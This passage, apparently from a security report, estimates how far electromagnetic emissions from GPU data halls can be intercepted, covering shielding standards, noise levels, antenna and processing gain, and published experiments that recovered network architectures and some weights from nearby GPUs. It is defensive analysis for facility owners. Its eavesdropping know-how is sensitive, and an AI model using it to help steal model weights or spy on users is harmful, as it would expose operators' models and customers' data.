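That standard is NSA 94-106, *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). According to *In Compliance*, it calls for 100 dB at 10 GHz. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a template that US military builders adapt for each project, also defaults to 100 dB from 50 MHz to 10 GHz. For magnetic fields, its default is 60 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kHz.

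Specifications often mention IEEE 299 as well, which is a method for measuring the shielding of enclosures at least 2 metres long in every dimension, from 9 kHz to 18 GHz (IEEE, 2007). It sets no minimum level of shielding, so "tested to IEEE 299" is meaningless without a figure in decibels. IEEE moved the standard to inactive status in March 2023 and has no project under way to revise it, but current specifications such as NAVFAC's still cite it.

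Because openings leak signal, NSA's test procedure has testers measure around the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters and any accessible joint, and at least once for every 180 square feet (17 square metres) of surface. The lowest reading counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure. NAVFAC also has builders run a leak detector along every weld, and warns that a weld that looks perfect may still fail.

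Vents are the hardest part of the shield to reconcile with cooling. NAVFAC specifies a metal honeycomb, which works because a wave can't travel along a metal tube narrower than half its wavelength. In a square tube much narrower than that, the wave loses about 27 dB over each length equal to the tube's width, so a cell four times as long as it is wide gives more than 100 dB. Air passes through the honeycomb slowly. A hall that produces 10 megawatts of heat, roughly the output of a thousand eight-accelerator servers, and warms its air by 12 °C needs about 690 cubic metres of air a second. At 3 metres a second, NAVFAC's rated speed for its vents, that would take 230 square metres of honeycomb. Cooling the hall with water avoids the need for most of that area, but every pipe then has to cross the shield.

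Size is another obstacle to shielding a GPU hall, which may cover thousands of square metres. NAVFAC's template covers rooms under 50 square metres and refers designers of larger ones to a specialist office. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012), a datasheet for a modular steel room marketed for NSA 94-106 work, lists standard sizes up to about 55 square metres, though the company also builds to order.

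Steel panels also block low-frequency magnetic fields less effectively. ETS-Lindgren claims 100 dB of attenuation at 200 kHz, but 56 dB at 10 kHz and 20 dB at 1 kHz. Because these fields fade so quickly with distance, 20 dB of shielding cuts their range only by a factor of about two, compared with ten for a radio wave.

A shielded room weakens radio waves far more than an ordinary building does. The table shows the reference case at 1 GHz for a receiving antenna with no gain.

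| Distance | Open air | Ordinary building (20 dB) | Shielded room (100 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −87 dBm | −107 dBm | −187 dBm |
| 100 m | −107 dBm | −127 dBm | −207 dBm |
| 1,000 m | −127 dBm | −147 dBm | −227 dBm |

The extra 80 dB is equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in free-space distance. An owner who can't shield a hall to this standard has to put more land around it instead. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* notes that ordinary secure rooms often rely on the distance to the perimeter.

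### The hall as an extended source

All of these figures treat the source as a point. ITU notes in a footnote to its formula that the field is inversely proportional to distance only beyond a certain range, which depends on the wavelength and the size of the source. Engineers usually put that range at twice the square of the source's width divided by the wavelength. At 1 GHz, it is about 4 metres for a server 80 cm wide and 67 km for a hall 100 metres long. The hall's figure would apply only if the whole hall radiated in phase, like one antenna. Servers run on separate clocks, so it makes more sense to treat each one as a small source at its own distance.

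Those distances differ a lot for a receiver close to the building. For example, a hall might be 100 metres long and 30 metres deep, with the nearest rack 2 metres inside the long wall. A receiver 10 metres outside the middle of that wall is then 12 metres from the nearest rack, 25 metres from the centre of the hall, and 51 metres from a rack at the end of the same row. In free space, the signal from the nearest rack arrives 6 dB stronger than one from the centre and 13 dB stronger than one from the end of the row. Signals from the end of the row also cross the wall at a shallow angle and have to pass other racks, so the real difference is probably larger.

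The nearest rack therefore sets the interception range, and owners should measure from it. If an owner drew a 100-metre circle around the centre of this hall, a receiver on the circle off the short end would be only 52 metres from the nearest rack, where the signal is almost 6 dB stronger than at the planned 100 metres.

The hall's total emission behaves differently from that of any single rack. If a row contains many equal sources, their combined power at a distance d from the middle of a row of length L is proportional to

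(2/d) × arctan(L/2d)

The signal from a 100-metre row of racks falls by only 15 dB between 10 and 100 metres, compared with 20 dB for a single rack. A surveyor who measured the whole hall from 10 metres and assumed a 20 dB loss would underestimate the signal at 100 metres by about 5 dB. Beyond a few hundred metres, the signal weakens with distance almost as it would from a point source.

Moving the most sensitive racks away from the wall helps for the same reason, but only against a nearby receiver. If the rack in the example stood 25 metres inside the wall instead of 2, the signal would be 9 dB weaker at a receiver 10 metres outside and 0.4 dB weaker at one 500 metres outside.

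## Ambient noise, receiver gain and the range calculation

In the reference case, a signal that has passed through an ordinary building reaches an antenna with no gain 100 metres away at −127 dBm, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Whether an eavesdropper can use a signal this weak depends on how much noise arrives with it and how much a better antenna and repeated listening can help.

### Thermal noise and receiver noise

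Every warm object emits radio noise, including the ground, a building's walls and the antenna itself. ITU's *Radio noise* (2021), the recommendation radio engineers consult for background noise levels, uses a reference temperature of 290 kelvin (17 °C), at which the noise power is −174 dBm per hertz of bandwidth. A receiver with a bandwidth of 1 MHz takes in a million times as much noise power, or 60 dB more, for a total of −114 dBm.

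The receiver's own electronics add more noise, which engineers state as a noise figure in decibels. If the noise from outside is at the thermal level, the noise floor is the thermal noise plus the noise figure. The reference case assumes a noise figure of 5 dB, so its noise floor is −109 dBm in 1 MHz. Kuhn gives 10 dB for a commercial receiver designed for TEMPEST measurements, while a good modern amplifier achieves about 1 dB at 1 GHz. Improving on that hardly helps, because an antenna pointed at a warm building still picks up roughly that building's thermal noise. A receiver that added no noise would extend the range in the reference case by a factor of only 1.8.

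### Man-made noise in cities and the countryside

Below a few hundred megahertz, the noise outdoors is usually well above the thermal level. Electrical machinery, power lines, vehicle ignition and electronic equipment all contribute. ITU gives the median level as

F = c − k log f

where F is the noise in dB above thermal noise and f is the frequency in MHz. The constant k is 27.7, and c is 76.8 for cities, 72.5 for residential areas and 67.2 for rural ones. The formula holds from 0.3 to 250 MHz. ITU also has a quiet rural category, for places far from any noise source, where most of the noise above about 30 MHz comes from the Milky Way. The table gives the median outdoor noise in dB above thermal noise.

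| Frequency | City | Residential | Rural | Quiet rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 77 | 73 | 67 | 54 |
| 30 MHz | 36 | 32 | 26 | 18 |
| 100 MHz | 21 | 17 | 12 | 6 |
| 250 MHz | 10 | 6 | 1 | below 0 |

A site with little radio noise can help an eavesdropper. At 100 MHz, a receiver with a noise figure of 5 dB has a noise floor about 9 dB lower in ordinary countryside than in a city, and about 14 dB lower at a quiet rural site. In open air and in the far field, the same equipment could pick up the same emission from nearly three times as far away in the countryside, and from almost five times as far at the quiet site. An owner who moves a hall out of town to get a wider boundary loses part of the benefit to the lower noise. Kuhn treats 30 metres at a quiet rural site as equivalent to 10 metres in a city.

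The effect is smaller at the switching frequencies of power converters. At 500 kHz the city is 23 dB noisier than the quiet rural site, but near-field signals weaken so steeply with distance that the lower noise at the rural site extends the range by a factor of only 2.4.

At 1 GHz the receiver's surroundings should matter little. If ITU's line for city noise continued beyond 250 MHz, it would fall to the thermal level at about 590 MHz. This roughly agrees with *Gap Analysis of Ambient Electromagnetic Noise Measurements* (Witvliet, 2024), which states that radio noise may dominate beyond 500 MHz in densely populated areas. A separate ITU recommendation on measuring noise lists man-made noise as relevant up to 1 GHz. The reference case uses the thermal floor, which is the cautious choice for an owner because any extra noise would shorten the range.

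According to Witvliet, the man-made noise values in the 2024 edition of ITU's *Radio noise* still rest on a limited set of measurements from between 1950 and 1970. There are far more electronic devices now, but rules also limit what each one may emit, so nobody can be sure whether the true level has risen or fallen. ITU has since collected 90,205 newer outdoor measurements, but about 80 per cent come from Japan and the rest from Europe and the United States. Witvliet warns that a curve fitted to them would mostly describe noise in Japan.

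Noise also varies widely around these medians. ITU puts city noise in the quietest tenth of the time at least 6.7 dB below the median, and an eavesdropper who can wait for such a period can work from about twice as far away. Being indoors may not reduce the noise, although Kuhn suggests that walls might weaken it for an eavesdropper in the same building as the target. European measurements from 2005 to 2007, reported by ITU, found indoor city noise 14 dB above thermal at 210 MHz and 16 dB above at 425 MHz, which is no quieter than the outdoor formula predicts.

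ITU's figures leave out radio transmitters, and the reference case also leaves out noise from neighbouring GPUs. Kuhn expects an eavesdropper to look for a part of the spectrum that no transmitter is using. This method works for the wideband pulses of digital circuits but not for a clock signal, which stays near one frequency. The core clock that Horvath and colleagues recorded at 2,565 MHz lies in a range that mobile networks use in many countries, so a nearby phone mast could drown it out, but the owner doesn't control the mast and should not count on it.

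### Antenna gain

A directional antenna's gain is the ratio of the power it collects from the direction it faces to the power an antenna with no directional preference would collect. Noise that arrives evenly from all sides does not increase with gain, so every decibel of antenna gain adds a decibel to the SNR. Noise from the hall itself arrives from the same direction as the signal, so the antenna strengthens both.

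The reference case assumes a gain of 20 dB, which at 1 GHz means a collecting area of about 0.7 square metres, roughly that of a dish 1.2 metres across. As an antenna that an eavesdropper could use without attracting attention, Kuhn chose a group of six television-type antennas with a combined gain of about 16 dB at 350 MHz. The group measured 1.3 by 1.1 by 0.43 metres, and he judged that it would fit easily behind a window or inside a suitable vehicle. He adds that doubling the frequency gives 5 to 6 dB more gain in the same space. The same volume could therefore provide about 24 dB at 1 GHz, so 20 dB is a realistic assumption.

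High-gain antennas are hard to conceal at low frequencies, which helps the hall's owner. At 100 MHz, a gain of 20 dB requires 72 square metres of collecting area, too much to hide in a van. Broadband antennas of the type that test laboratories use have gains of only 2 to 6 dB. With a gain of 5 dB, the range in the reference case would fall from about 120 metres to 21.

### Processing gain

Adding up M aligned copies of a repeated signal improves the SNR by a factor of M. The signal voltages add directly, so the signal's power grows M² times, while the noise differs from one copy to the next and its power grows only M times. In decibels,

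processing gain = 10 log M

For 10,000 copies, the gain is 40 dB. This extends the range a hundredfold in open air and in the far field, but less than fivefold in the near field.

Extending the range this way is slow. If a computation repeats once a second, collecting 10,000 copies takes just under three hours. Another tenfold increase in range requires a million copies, which take almost 12 days.

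The copies must also line up. Suppose a computation repeats every millisecond and the eavesdropper wants to add 10,000 copies of a signal 1 MHz wide. To keep the last copy within half a microsecond of the first, they must know the repetition rate to one part in 20 million over the ten seconds. The quartz crystals that time electronic equipment are much less steady. *Compromising Emanations of LCD TV Sets* (Kuhn, 2013) allows for a short-term drift with temperature of up to 10 parts per million, which could put the copies 100 microseconds out of step after ten seconds. The eavesdropper therefore has to follow the drift as it happens.

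In *Benefits of Coherent Demodulation for Eavesdropping on HDMI Emissions* (2024), Erdeljan and Kuhn recorded emissions from a small computer's video cable for half a second from 5 metres away and averaged about 30 screen refreshes. They preserved the signal's phase, meaning its position within each cycle, whereas earlier demonstrations had kept only its strength. Text became easier to read in every colour combination they compared, including one chosen to look uniform to a receiver that measures only strength. The oscillators in the target and the receiver drifted by up to 30 degrees of phase within a dozen refreshes, so averaging for longer would require a circuit or program to correct for the drift continually. This is possible when the signal is strong enough to track.

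Preserving the phase matters most when the signal is far below the noise. A receiver that averages only the strengths of M copies then gains closer to 5 log M dB than 10 log M dB, a rule familiar from radar. Averaging ten thousand copies would then gain about 20 dB instead of 40, and the range would grow tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

Three of the four televisions tested in Kuhn's 2013 study emitted clear radio signals related to the picture, but the timing of those signals differed from set to set, even though all four followed the same broadcast standard. On one set, the pixel clock swept between 48.0 and 50.3 MHz almost 30,000 times a second and the picture jumped sideways after every frame, so a receiver with a fixed line rate could not produce a stable image. GPU clocks are similarly irregular, as they are often swept across a range of frequencies in the same way and can jump between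 frequencies as the load changes.

The work in a hall, such as processing a customer's text, may not repeat. Every request uses the model's weights, but the input differs, and the part of the emission that depends on the input acts as additional noise. The timing may also vary as the server groups requests. Horvath and colleagues' test of a single weight used 300,000 recordings, made within a metre of the chip and in much more regular conditions. If every recording had lined up perfectly, the processing gain would have been 55 dB. At 10 metres, the same test would need a hundred times as many recordings, or 30 million.

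### The range equation

The range calculation adds these gains and losses in decibels. The SNR at the eavesdropper's receiver is

SNR = P − B − L + A + G − N

where P is the source power, B the building attenuation, L the loss in open air, A the antenna gain, G the processing gain and N the noise floor. If S is the lowest SNR that is enough for the information sought, and L follows the free-space formula, the range d satisfies

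20 log d = P − B + A + G − N − S − 20 log f + 27.55

with d in metres and f in MHz.

The reference case has no processing gain and requires an SNR of 0 dB, meaning the signal is as strong as the noise. This is cautious, since Kuhn puts the SNR needed to read text from a screen at 10 dB or more. Kuhn nevertheless suggests 0 dB as the security requirement, to leave room for better recognition methods. No SNR value sharply separates safe from unsafe, and some researchers avoid choosing one. Tanaka (2008), for example, defines the leak as a channel capacity, the highest rate at which the path from machine to receiver could carry information.

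| Term | Reference case |
|---|---|
| Source power, P | −35 dBm |
| Building attenuation, B | 20 dB |
| Antenna gain, A | 20 dB |
| Processing gain, G | 0 dB |
| Noise floor in 1 MHz, N | −109 dBm |
| Required SNR, S | 0 dB |

The source power, building loss and antenna gain add up to −35 dBm, which is 74 dB above the noise floor. The signal can therefore lose 74 dB in open air. At 1 GHz it loses that much in about 120 metres.

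By this figure, a receiver 120 metres away could just detect an emission as strong as the law allows. This does not mean that the receiver could recover data, because the calculation counts the whole emission, including the carrier, as useful signal.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If the data-bearing part of the emission is 30 dB weaker than the whole, the range falls from 120 metres to about 4. For sidebands, that level corresponds to data that changes the carrier's amplitude by about 6 per cent. If the rack stands 2 metres inside the outer wall, the eavesdropper would have to be within about 2 metres of the building.

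If the same weak signal repeats and the eavesdropper averages 10,000 aligned copies, the 40 dB processing gain more than makes up for the 30 dB, and the range becomes about 380 metres. This assumes a clear view from a height. For a receiver 1.5 metres above flat ground, the ground reflection would reduce the range to about 220 metres.

Each remaining row of the table changes one number in the reference case. The building losses in these rows come from the ITU's building model, in which 90 per cent of positions in a traditional building have a loss above 6 dB and the median loss in a thermally efficient building is 31 dB.

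| Change to the reference case | Range |
|---|---|
| None | 120 m |
| Data-bearing part 30 dB weaker | 4 m |
| Data-bearing part 30 dB weaker, 10,000 copies averaged | 380 m |
| Source 20 dB below the legal limit | 12 m |
| Building attenuation 6 dB | 600 m |
| Building attenuation 31 dB | 34 m |
| Receiver noise figure 10 dB | 67 m |
| Required SNR 10 dB | 38 m |

The ranges run from 4 to 600 metres, a factor of 150, and every assumption behind them is defensible. The two results for weak data are almost a hundredfold apart, and they differ only in whether the work repeats and whether the eavesdropper can line up the copies. If the source strength, the building loss and the data-bearing part each had a standard deviation of 10 dB, the combined standard deviation would be about 17 dB, a factor of seven in distance. With a central estimate of 120 metres, the true range would then lie outside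 16 to 880 metres about a third of the time. The 10 dB is an illustration, since nobody has published the actual spread for a GPU hall.

The owner can reduce the uncertainty in some of these terms by having engineers measure how much a server radiates and how much a wall blocks. This is worthwhile because an error of 20 dB in either changes the calculated range tenfold. The owner cannot measure the eavesdropper's antenna or how long the eavesdropper is willing to listen, and has to assume values for both.

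Television licence inspections provide a rough check on the equation. Older sets emitted a steady carrier from their tuners, which inspectors in some countries used to find unlicensed viewers. In his 2013 study, Kuhn gives typical field strengths of 35 to 55 dBµV/m at 3 metres and says that inspectors could detect the carrier from 30 to 50 metres. Those field strengths correspond to source powers of −60 to −40 dBm. For an assumed 14 dB of loss in the house, an antenna gain of 10 dB and a receiver bandwidth of 10 kHz, the equation predicts ranges of about 60 to 600 metres. It probably overestimates the range, though inspectors also had little reason to work from farther away because they needed to tell one house from the next.

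### Kuhn's published method

Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* is the best-known public model for this calculation. It uses the same terms as the range equation, but solves for the strongest emission that is safe at a given distance instead of the range of a given emission.

Kuhn worked out an example for displays, with the eavesdropper 30 metres away using the 16 dB antenna group and a receiver with a 50 MHz bandwidth. He assumed the building would weaken the signal by only 5 dB, because about a tenth of buildings weaken it no more than that. He also assumed a processing gain of 15 dB, which corresponds to averaging 32 screen refreshes. With a required SNR of 0 dB, a display could emit at most 41 dBµV/m, measured one metre away across the 50 MHz band.

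Compared like for like, this is 61 dB stricter than the limit that international interference rules then set for household equipment. Since 60 dB corresponds to a factor of 1,000 in free-space distance, Kuhn concluded that legal equipment could emit pulses that an eavesdropper might, under ideal conditions, receive kilometres away. In his own demonstrations, the readable signals had peak source powers of 10 to 240 nanowatts, or −50 to −36 dBm, so the strongest was about 1 dB below the reference case's −35 dBm. But a display is an easier target than a GPU at the same power, because its cable carries the picture directly and repeats it many times a second.

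Kuhn's calculation may also explain why governments specify such heavy shielding. Office equipment would need a room with 60 dB of attenuation to protect it from a receiver 30 metres away, and another 40 dB if the receiver were 30 centimetres outside the wall. The total of 100 dB matches NSA's specification for shielded enclosures, though NSA may not have reasoned the same way. The Class A limits for data-centre equipment allow emissions about 10 dB higher, so by the same argument a hall would need about 70 dB against a receiver at 30 metres.

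How the method treats bandwidth matters if it is applied to GPUs. A sharp pulse's voltage grows in proportion to the receiver's bandwidth, while the noise voltage grows only with its square root. Widening the receiver from 1 MHz to 50 MHz could improve the SNR by 17 dB and extend the reference case from 120 metres to about 850. Kuhn expects a smaller improvement in practice, because other computers nearby also emit pulses. For a clock or a regulator, a wider receiver only adds noise.

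Kuhn designed the limit for video signals and thought it would probably also protect against other radiated emissions above about 5 MHz. He excluded low-frequency magnetic fields, so the method does not cover the switching frequencies of power converters. He also thought other emissions were unlikely to offer much more processing gain than video, except perhaps signals that malicious software broadcasts on purpose.

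That last judgement is the most doubtful one for a GPU hall. Kuhn chose 32 refreshes because he expected that an eavesdropper who saw nothing after that many would struggle to aim the antenna, find the right frequency and match the refresh rate. An automated search might not stop there, and a model's weights may stay in use for months. Using 10,000 copies instead of 32 adds 25 dB, which multiplies the distance by 18. But a server's work is much less regular than a screen refresh, so the eavesdropper might never get the copies to line up.

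Witvliet's criticism of the noise data affects only part of Kuhn's result. The main limit assumes a quiet site, where ITU's formula for noise from the Milky Way gives about the level Kuhn used. Noise from the Milky Way has not changed since the 1970s. The 10 dB allowance for cities, however, depends on the old measurements of man-made noise.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Emission Security Limits for Compromising Emanations Using Electromagnetic Emanation Security Channel Analysis*, measured how signals between 200 and 1,000 MHz weaken indoors. They proposed separate limits for periodic and aperiodic signals, because an eavesdropper can average only the periodic ones. Each limit has two levels, depending on the attenuation and on how confidential the information is, which gives an owner more choice than Kuhn's single figure.

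Sekiguchi and Seto (2013), in *Study on Maximum Receivable Distance for Radiated Emission of Information Technology Equipment*, calculated a distance instead of a limit. They assumed equipment that emits as much as the interference rules allow, a commercial high-performance receiver and free-space loss, much as the reference case does. Du and Zhang (2017), in *Estimating the eavesdropping distance for radiated emission and conducted emission*, added losses along the path and used experimental data for the source. They also estimated a separate distance for signals carried along a cable, and concluded that equipment that meets the interference rules may still leak information. Their estimates, like Kuhn's, were for a display.

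## What researchers have received from GPUs, and from how far

The ranges calculated so far for a GPU hall run from 4 to 600 metres. Every public experiment that could narrow this range used one desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, and the receiver was between 25 centimetres and a little over 10 metres away. Some researchers worked out what the card's user was doing. Others recovered a neural network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) or tried to recover its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A few hundred values describe most architectures, but even a small language model has a billion weights, so an eavesdropper needs far less signal to recover the architecture than the weights.

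The two oldest of these experiments date from 2022. Zhan and colleagues identified websites, and Liang, Zhan and colleagues, who were largely the same team, identified network layers in the workshop paper *CLAIRVOYANCE*. Two other teams published in 2026, Xiao and colleagues with their ModelSpy system and Horvath and colleagues with *Kraken*.

| Experiment | Target | Information sought | Distance and obstacle | Result |
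|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | GTX 1650, case with translucent side | Which of 50 websites | 6 m, open | 93.2% correct |
| Zhan and colleagues | RX 580, all-metal case | Which of 50 websites | 6 m, open | 78.3% correct |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | Layers of two image networks | 2 m, open and through drywall | Layers identified by eye, no rate given |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer cards | Type of layer running at each moment | 1 m, open | 97.6% correct |
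| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | Same | 5 m, open | Above 86.7% correct |
| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | Same | 7 m, open | 42.3% correct |
| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | Same | Next room, concrete wall | 96.1% correct |
| Xiao and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Over 10 m, dish antenna | Preliminary, no rate given |
| Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 | One weight in each of three matrices | 1 m, through glass | True value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th of 5,106 |

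### Websites and layers in 2022

Zhan and colleagues tested six consumer cards one at a time in a desktop computer, moving an antenna around it. They counted a signal as received if its SNR after processing was at least 7 dB. When the case had a translucent side panel, they received every card from more than 3 metres away in almost every direction. Some signals still met the threshold at 6 metres, where the office ended, so they could not measure the maximum distance for those cards.

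To test what the signals revealed, the researchers trained a classifier on recordings of the card opening 50 popular websites, then had it identify websites from recordings made in a different direction. A random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time. With the GTX 1650, the classifier was right 95.4 per cent of the time at 3 metres and 93.2 per cent at 6 metres, so the extra distance made little difference. The test was easy in one respect, because the user only visited sites on the list.

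The software affected accuracy much more than the distance did. With an RTX 3060, a classifier trained on recordings made under Linux was right only about 5 per cent of the time on recordings made under Windows, and one trained on Windows recordings did no better on Linux ones. A classifier trained on both was right 64 per cent of the time, about as often as the Windows classifier was on Windows recordings.

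When the same card's memory clock could change speed, the classifier identified 63.9 per cent of the websites from within a metre. When the researchers locked the clock and used the emission that follows memory traffic instead, accuracy rose to 89.1 per cent.

Liang and colleagues recorded that second kind of emission from an RTX 2080 running a neural network. When the network started, the card moved to a high performance level and stayed there, so the emission appeared without anyone locking the clock. Accelerators in a hall are busy most of the time, so they would probably behave similarly.

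The researchers identified the layers by looking at the recording. The signal from a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, began with sharp spikes and ended with a gap, and they could estimate the number and size of the filters fairly well from its duration. At 2 metres they could make out the main layers of VGG16 and ResNet18, two well-known image networks. Behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition the signal was weaker, but they could still recognise the layers after processing it. They could not tell the shortest layers apart, and the method failed when the input images were very small. They call the work preliminary and say that the method cannot recover weights.

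### Layers at up to six metres

Xiao and colleagues interpreted the signals with a neural network instead of by eye. They tested five Nvidia cards released between 2020 and 2023: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. For training, they recorded memory traffic for 2,300 networks, which a program could do automatically inside their own computers, and radio emissions for only 260 more. They then tested the system on 260 networks not used in training, which had between 2 and 152 layers.

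With the receiver a metre away, the system identified the right type of layer for 97.6 per cent of the moments in a recording, a measure that gives most weight to the layers that take longest. It also got 94.0 per cent of the layer settings right, such as filter size. A stricter measure is the number of layers that must be added, removed or changed to correct the system's list of layers, as a share of the list's true length. This averaged 0.14 and was 0.20 for ResNet-101.

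The researchers built networks from the imperfect architectures they had recovered and trained them on the same image data as the originals. The copies' accuracy was within a percentage point of the originals'. The researchers also used the copies to design images that would fool the original network, and these succeeded almost as often as images designed with the exact architecture.

The distance tests used only the RTX 3060 Ti and 100 unseen networks, with the receiver hidden in a backpack. At 5 metres the system was still more than 86.7 per cent accurate on layers and 81.7 per cent on their settings. At 7 metres its accuracy on layers was 42.3 per cent, which may be no better than guessing, because always naming the most time-consuming type of layer would also be right fairly often. The researchers put the working distance at 6 metres.

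In free space, moving from 5 to 7 metres weakens the signal by only 3 dB, so the system works within a narrow margin, and beyond a certain point a small extra loss ruins its accuracy. This also explains why walls seemed to matter little. Through a concrete wall, the accuracy fell only from 97.1 to 96.1 per cent for layers and from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent for settings, and wood and glass had even less effect. A receiver a metre from the card gets about 14 dB more signal than one at 5 metres, where the system still worked, so it can lose several decibels in a wall with little effect on accuracy. At 5 metres the same wall would probably have stopped the system from working.

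The losses that Zhan and colleagues measured fit this explanation. At 1 metre, a plaster wall weakened the signals from their six cards by at most 1.3 dB, and a concrete wall about 15 centimetres thick weakened them by 4.3 to 8.6 dB. Those signals were below the 5 GHz that Xiao and colleagues used, and concrete blocks more at higher frequencies. Both concrete walls stood between rooms, so the results are weak evidence of how much the outer wall of a hall would block, for which the reference case allows 20 dB.

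Radio interference had a larger effect than walls. When Xiao and colleagues placed a Wi-Fi access point a metre from the computer and another device downloaded data through it, accuracy fell to 88.4 per cent for layers and 80.7 per cent for settings. With the access point 2 metres away, accuracy was nearly back to normal. The access point transmitted at 5.18 GHz, well outside the 8 MHz band that the receiver was recording around 5 GHz, so a transmitter inside that band would presumably have reduced accuracy further.

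The system was also less accurate on cards and software that were not in its training data. When trained on one card and tested on another, it averaged 91.6 per cent if both cards were from Nvidia's 30 series, 85.5 per cent if both were from the 40 series, and 70.5 per cent if they were from different series. When the researchers trained it on networks running in PyTorch, a common software library for AI, and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, another such library, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent. Training on both libraries brought it back to 95 per cent.

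The longest distance in any of these papers, over 10 metres, is also the least documented. Xiao and colleagues mention a preliminary experiment in which a dish antenna worked from that far away, but give no accuracy. They have published their code and a set of recordings, so others can check the analysis, but checking the reception would take new recordings.

The 6-metre result can be compared with the range equation, using the reference case's source power of −35 dBm, no building, a frequency of 5 GHz and a bandwidth of 8 MHz. The equation predicts a range of 11 metres for an antenna with 2 dB of gain. The researchers also had a flat panel antenna 20 centimetres square, with a gain of about 19 dB judging by its area, for which the equation predicts 76 metres. They do not say which antenna they used for the distance test. The part of the emission that revealed the layers was therefore probably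 between 5 and 22 dB weaker than the legal limit, and weaker still if their smoothing of the signal counts as processing gain. This supports the earlier assumption that the useful part of an emission is much weaker than the whole.

### One weight at a metre

Weights are much harder to recover than layers, because the emission depends on them only slightly. The *Kraken* tests described earlier showed only that the emission of an RTX 4090 changed when a weight changed. Horvath and colleagues then tried to determine the weight's value with an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, through a sheet of glass. The target was again Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights.

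The researchers ran the model on 4,000 different inputs, 500 times each, making 2 million recordings in total. They averaged the 500 recordings of each input to reduce the noise. For every possible value of the weight, they then calculated how many bits each input would flip in the chip's registers, the small stores that hold intermediate results. Flipping more bits takes more energy, so the predictions for the true value should match the measured signal best. They ranked all the candidate values by how well their predictions matched.

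The chip adds up eight products before it stores a result, so each stored number depends on eight weights. The researchers simplified the search by assuming that they already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They repeated this for one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The true values had key ranks of 0, 4 and 11, where the key rank is the number of wrong values that scored higher.

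These rankings are very unlikely to be luck. A random ordering would put a weight's true value in the top 12 of 5,106 only about once in 400 tries, and the true values of all three weights ranked that high. But the paper presents these weights as examples, so a typical weight may rank worse.

Without the seven known weights, the search would cover up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight. The eavesdropper would also have to hold part of the calculation constant from one run to the next. That is hard with a language model, because the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers that the eavesdropper can't choose. Horvath and colleagues call exploiting the far-field signal "not yet practical" and note that metal shielding would prevent the attack from a distance.

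Distance made a clear difference even within the laboratory. A million recordings at 25 centimetres without the glass gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimetres with it. The range equation would predict this, since quadrupling the distance weakens the signal by 12 dB in free space, and making up for that takes 16 times as many recordings.

The free-space rule may not apply at these distances. Horvath and colleagues calculated from the chip's size that the far field begins about a centimetre away, but they warn that other parts may be radiating. If the whole card, about 30 centimetres long, acted as the antenna, the far field at this frequency would begin about 1.5 metres away, beyond both of their measuring points. The signal could then weaken faster or more slowly between 25 centimetres and a metre than it would farther out.

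The number of tokens a language model produced was much easier to read from the same recordings. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model makes one pass through its network to produce each one. Horvath and colleagues could see each pass in the emission and so count the tokens, from one to five. The first pass took longer than the rest, and a larger batch, meaning more inputs processed at once, made each pass longer. An eavesdropper with a signal like this could learn the length of a reply but not its words, though in a busy service each pass produces tokens for many users.

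### What a probe beside the chip can recover

Researchers have recovered a neural network's weights with a probe almost touching the hardware. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues removed the heat sinks from two Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for devices such as cameras and robots, and placed a probe among the capacitors next to the chip. They recovered weights one at a time from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network.

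On the older module, collecting the recordings took 10 days and lining them up took another day or two. After that, each weight took about six minutes of computing, and none needed more than 20 million recordings. On the newer module, collecting the recordings and lining them up took only a day each. The method required the attacker to know the network's architecture and its inputs. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the devices.

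In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues improved on this by modelling the combined energy use of 32 parallel calculations instead of one. On the newer Jetson module, they extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. In the best case, the true value ranked first after just over 10,000 recordings, while 2 million recordings of the RTX 4090 at a metre gave an uncertain result. Not all of this difference comes from distance, because the RTX 4090 is a much larger chip that does far more at once, and the networks also differed.

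Maia and colleagues held a magnetic sensor against a GPU's power cable, and their method could work out the architecture of unfamiliar networks from the clean signal. This is another example of how much proximity helps. To compare the method with ModelSpy, Xiao and colleagues retrained it on their own radio recordings after removing the noise. It identified the right layer 87.1 per cent of the time, but its lists of layers needed corrections averaging 49 per cent of their length, against 14 per cent for ModelSpy.

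Moving the sensor from 5 millimetres to 5 metres away would weaken the received power by at least 120 dB, because the magnetic field around a cable's supply and return wires falls with at least the square of distance. These near-field results are therefore evidence about someone who gets inside the hall, such as a technician or a visitor, and not about a listener at the fence.

### From a desktop to a hall

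Several differences between these experiments and a hall would shorten the range. The building is the largest difference that an owner can measure. If an outer wall weakens the signal by 20 dB, ModelSpy's range of 6 metres would shrink to 60 centimetres. Data-centre accelerators also keep their memory inside the chip package, which probably weakens the memory emissions that most of the experiments relied on.

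An eavesdropper would also have trouble preparing. All of these teams had the same model of card as the target, or a closely related one, and could run any software on it. Companies that train large models often write their own training software, and the results for Linux and Windows, or PyTorch and TensorFlow, suggest that unfamiliar software can remove most of the advantage of practising on a similar card. An eavesdropper can rent time on a data-centre accelerator but cannot normally put an antenna next to it, so they would have to buy a server, which would be too expensive for a hobbyist but not for an intelligence service.

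The experiments recorded one network running on one card, usually one run at a time. In a hall, a large model is spread over many accelerators, each handling a different part of it, and a commercial service processes overlapping requests. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of different GPUs, but they left that for future work.

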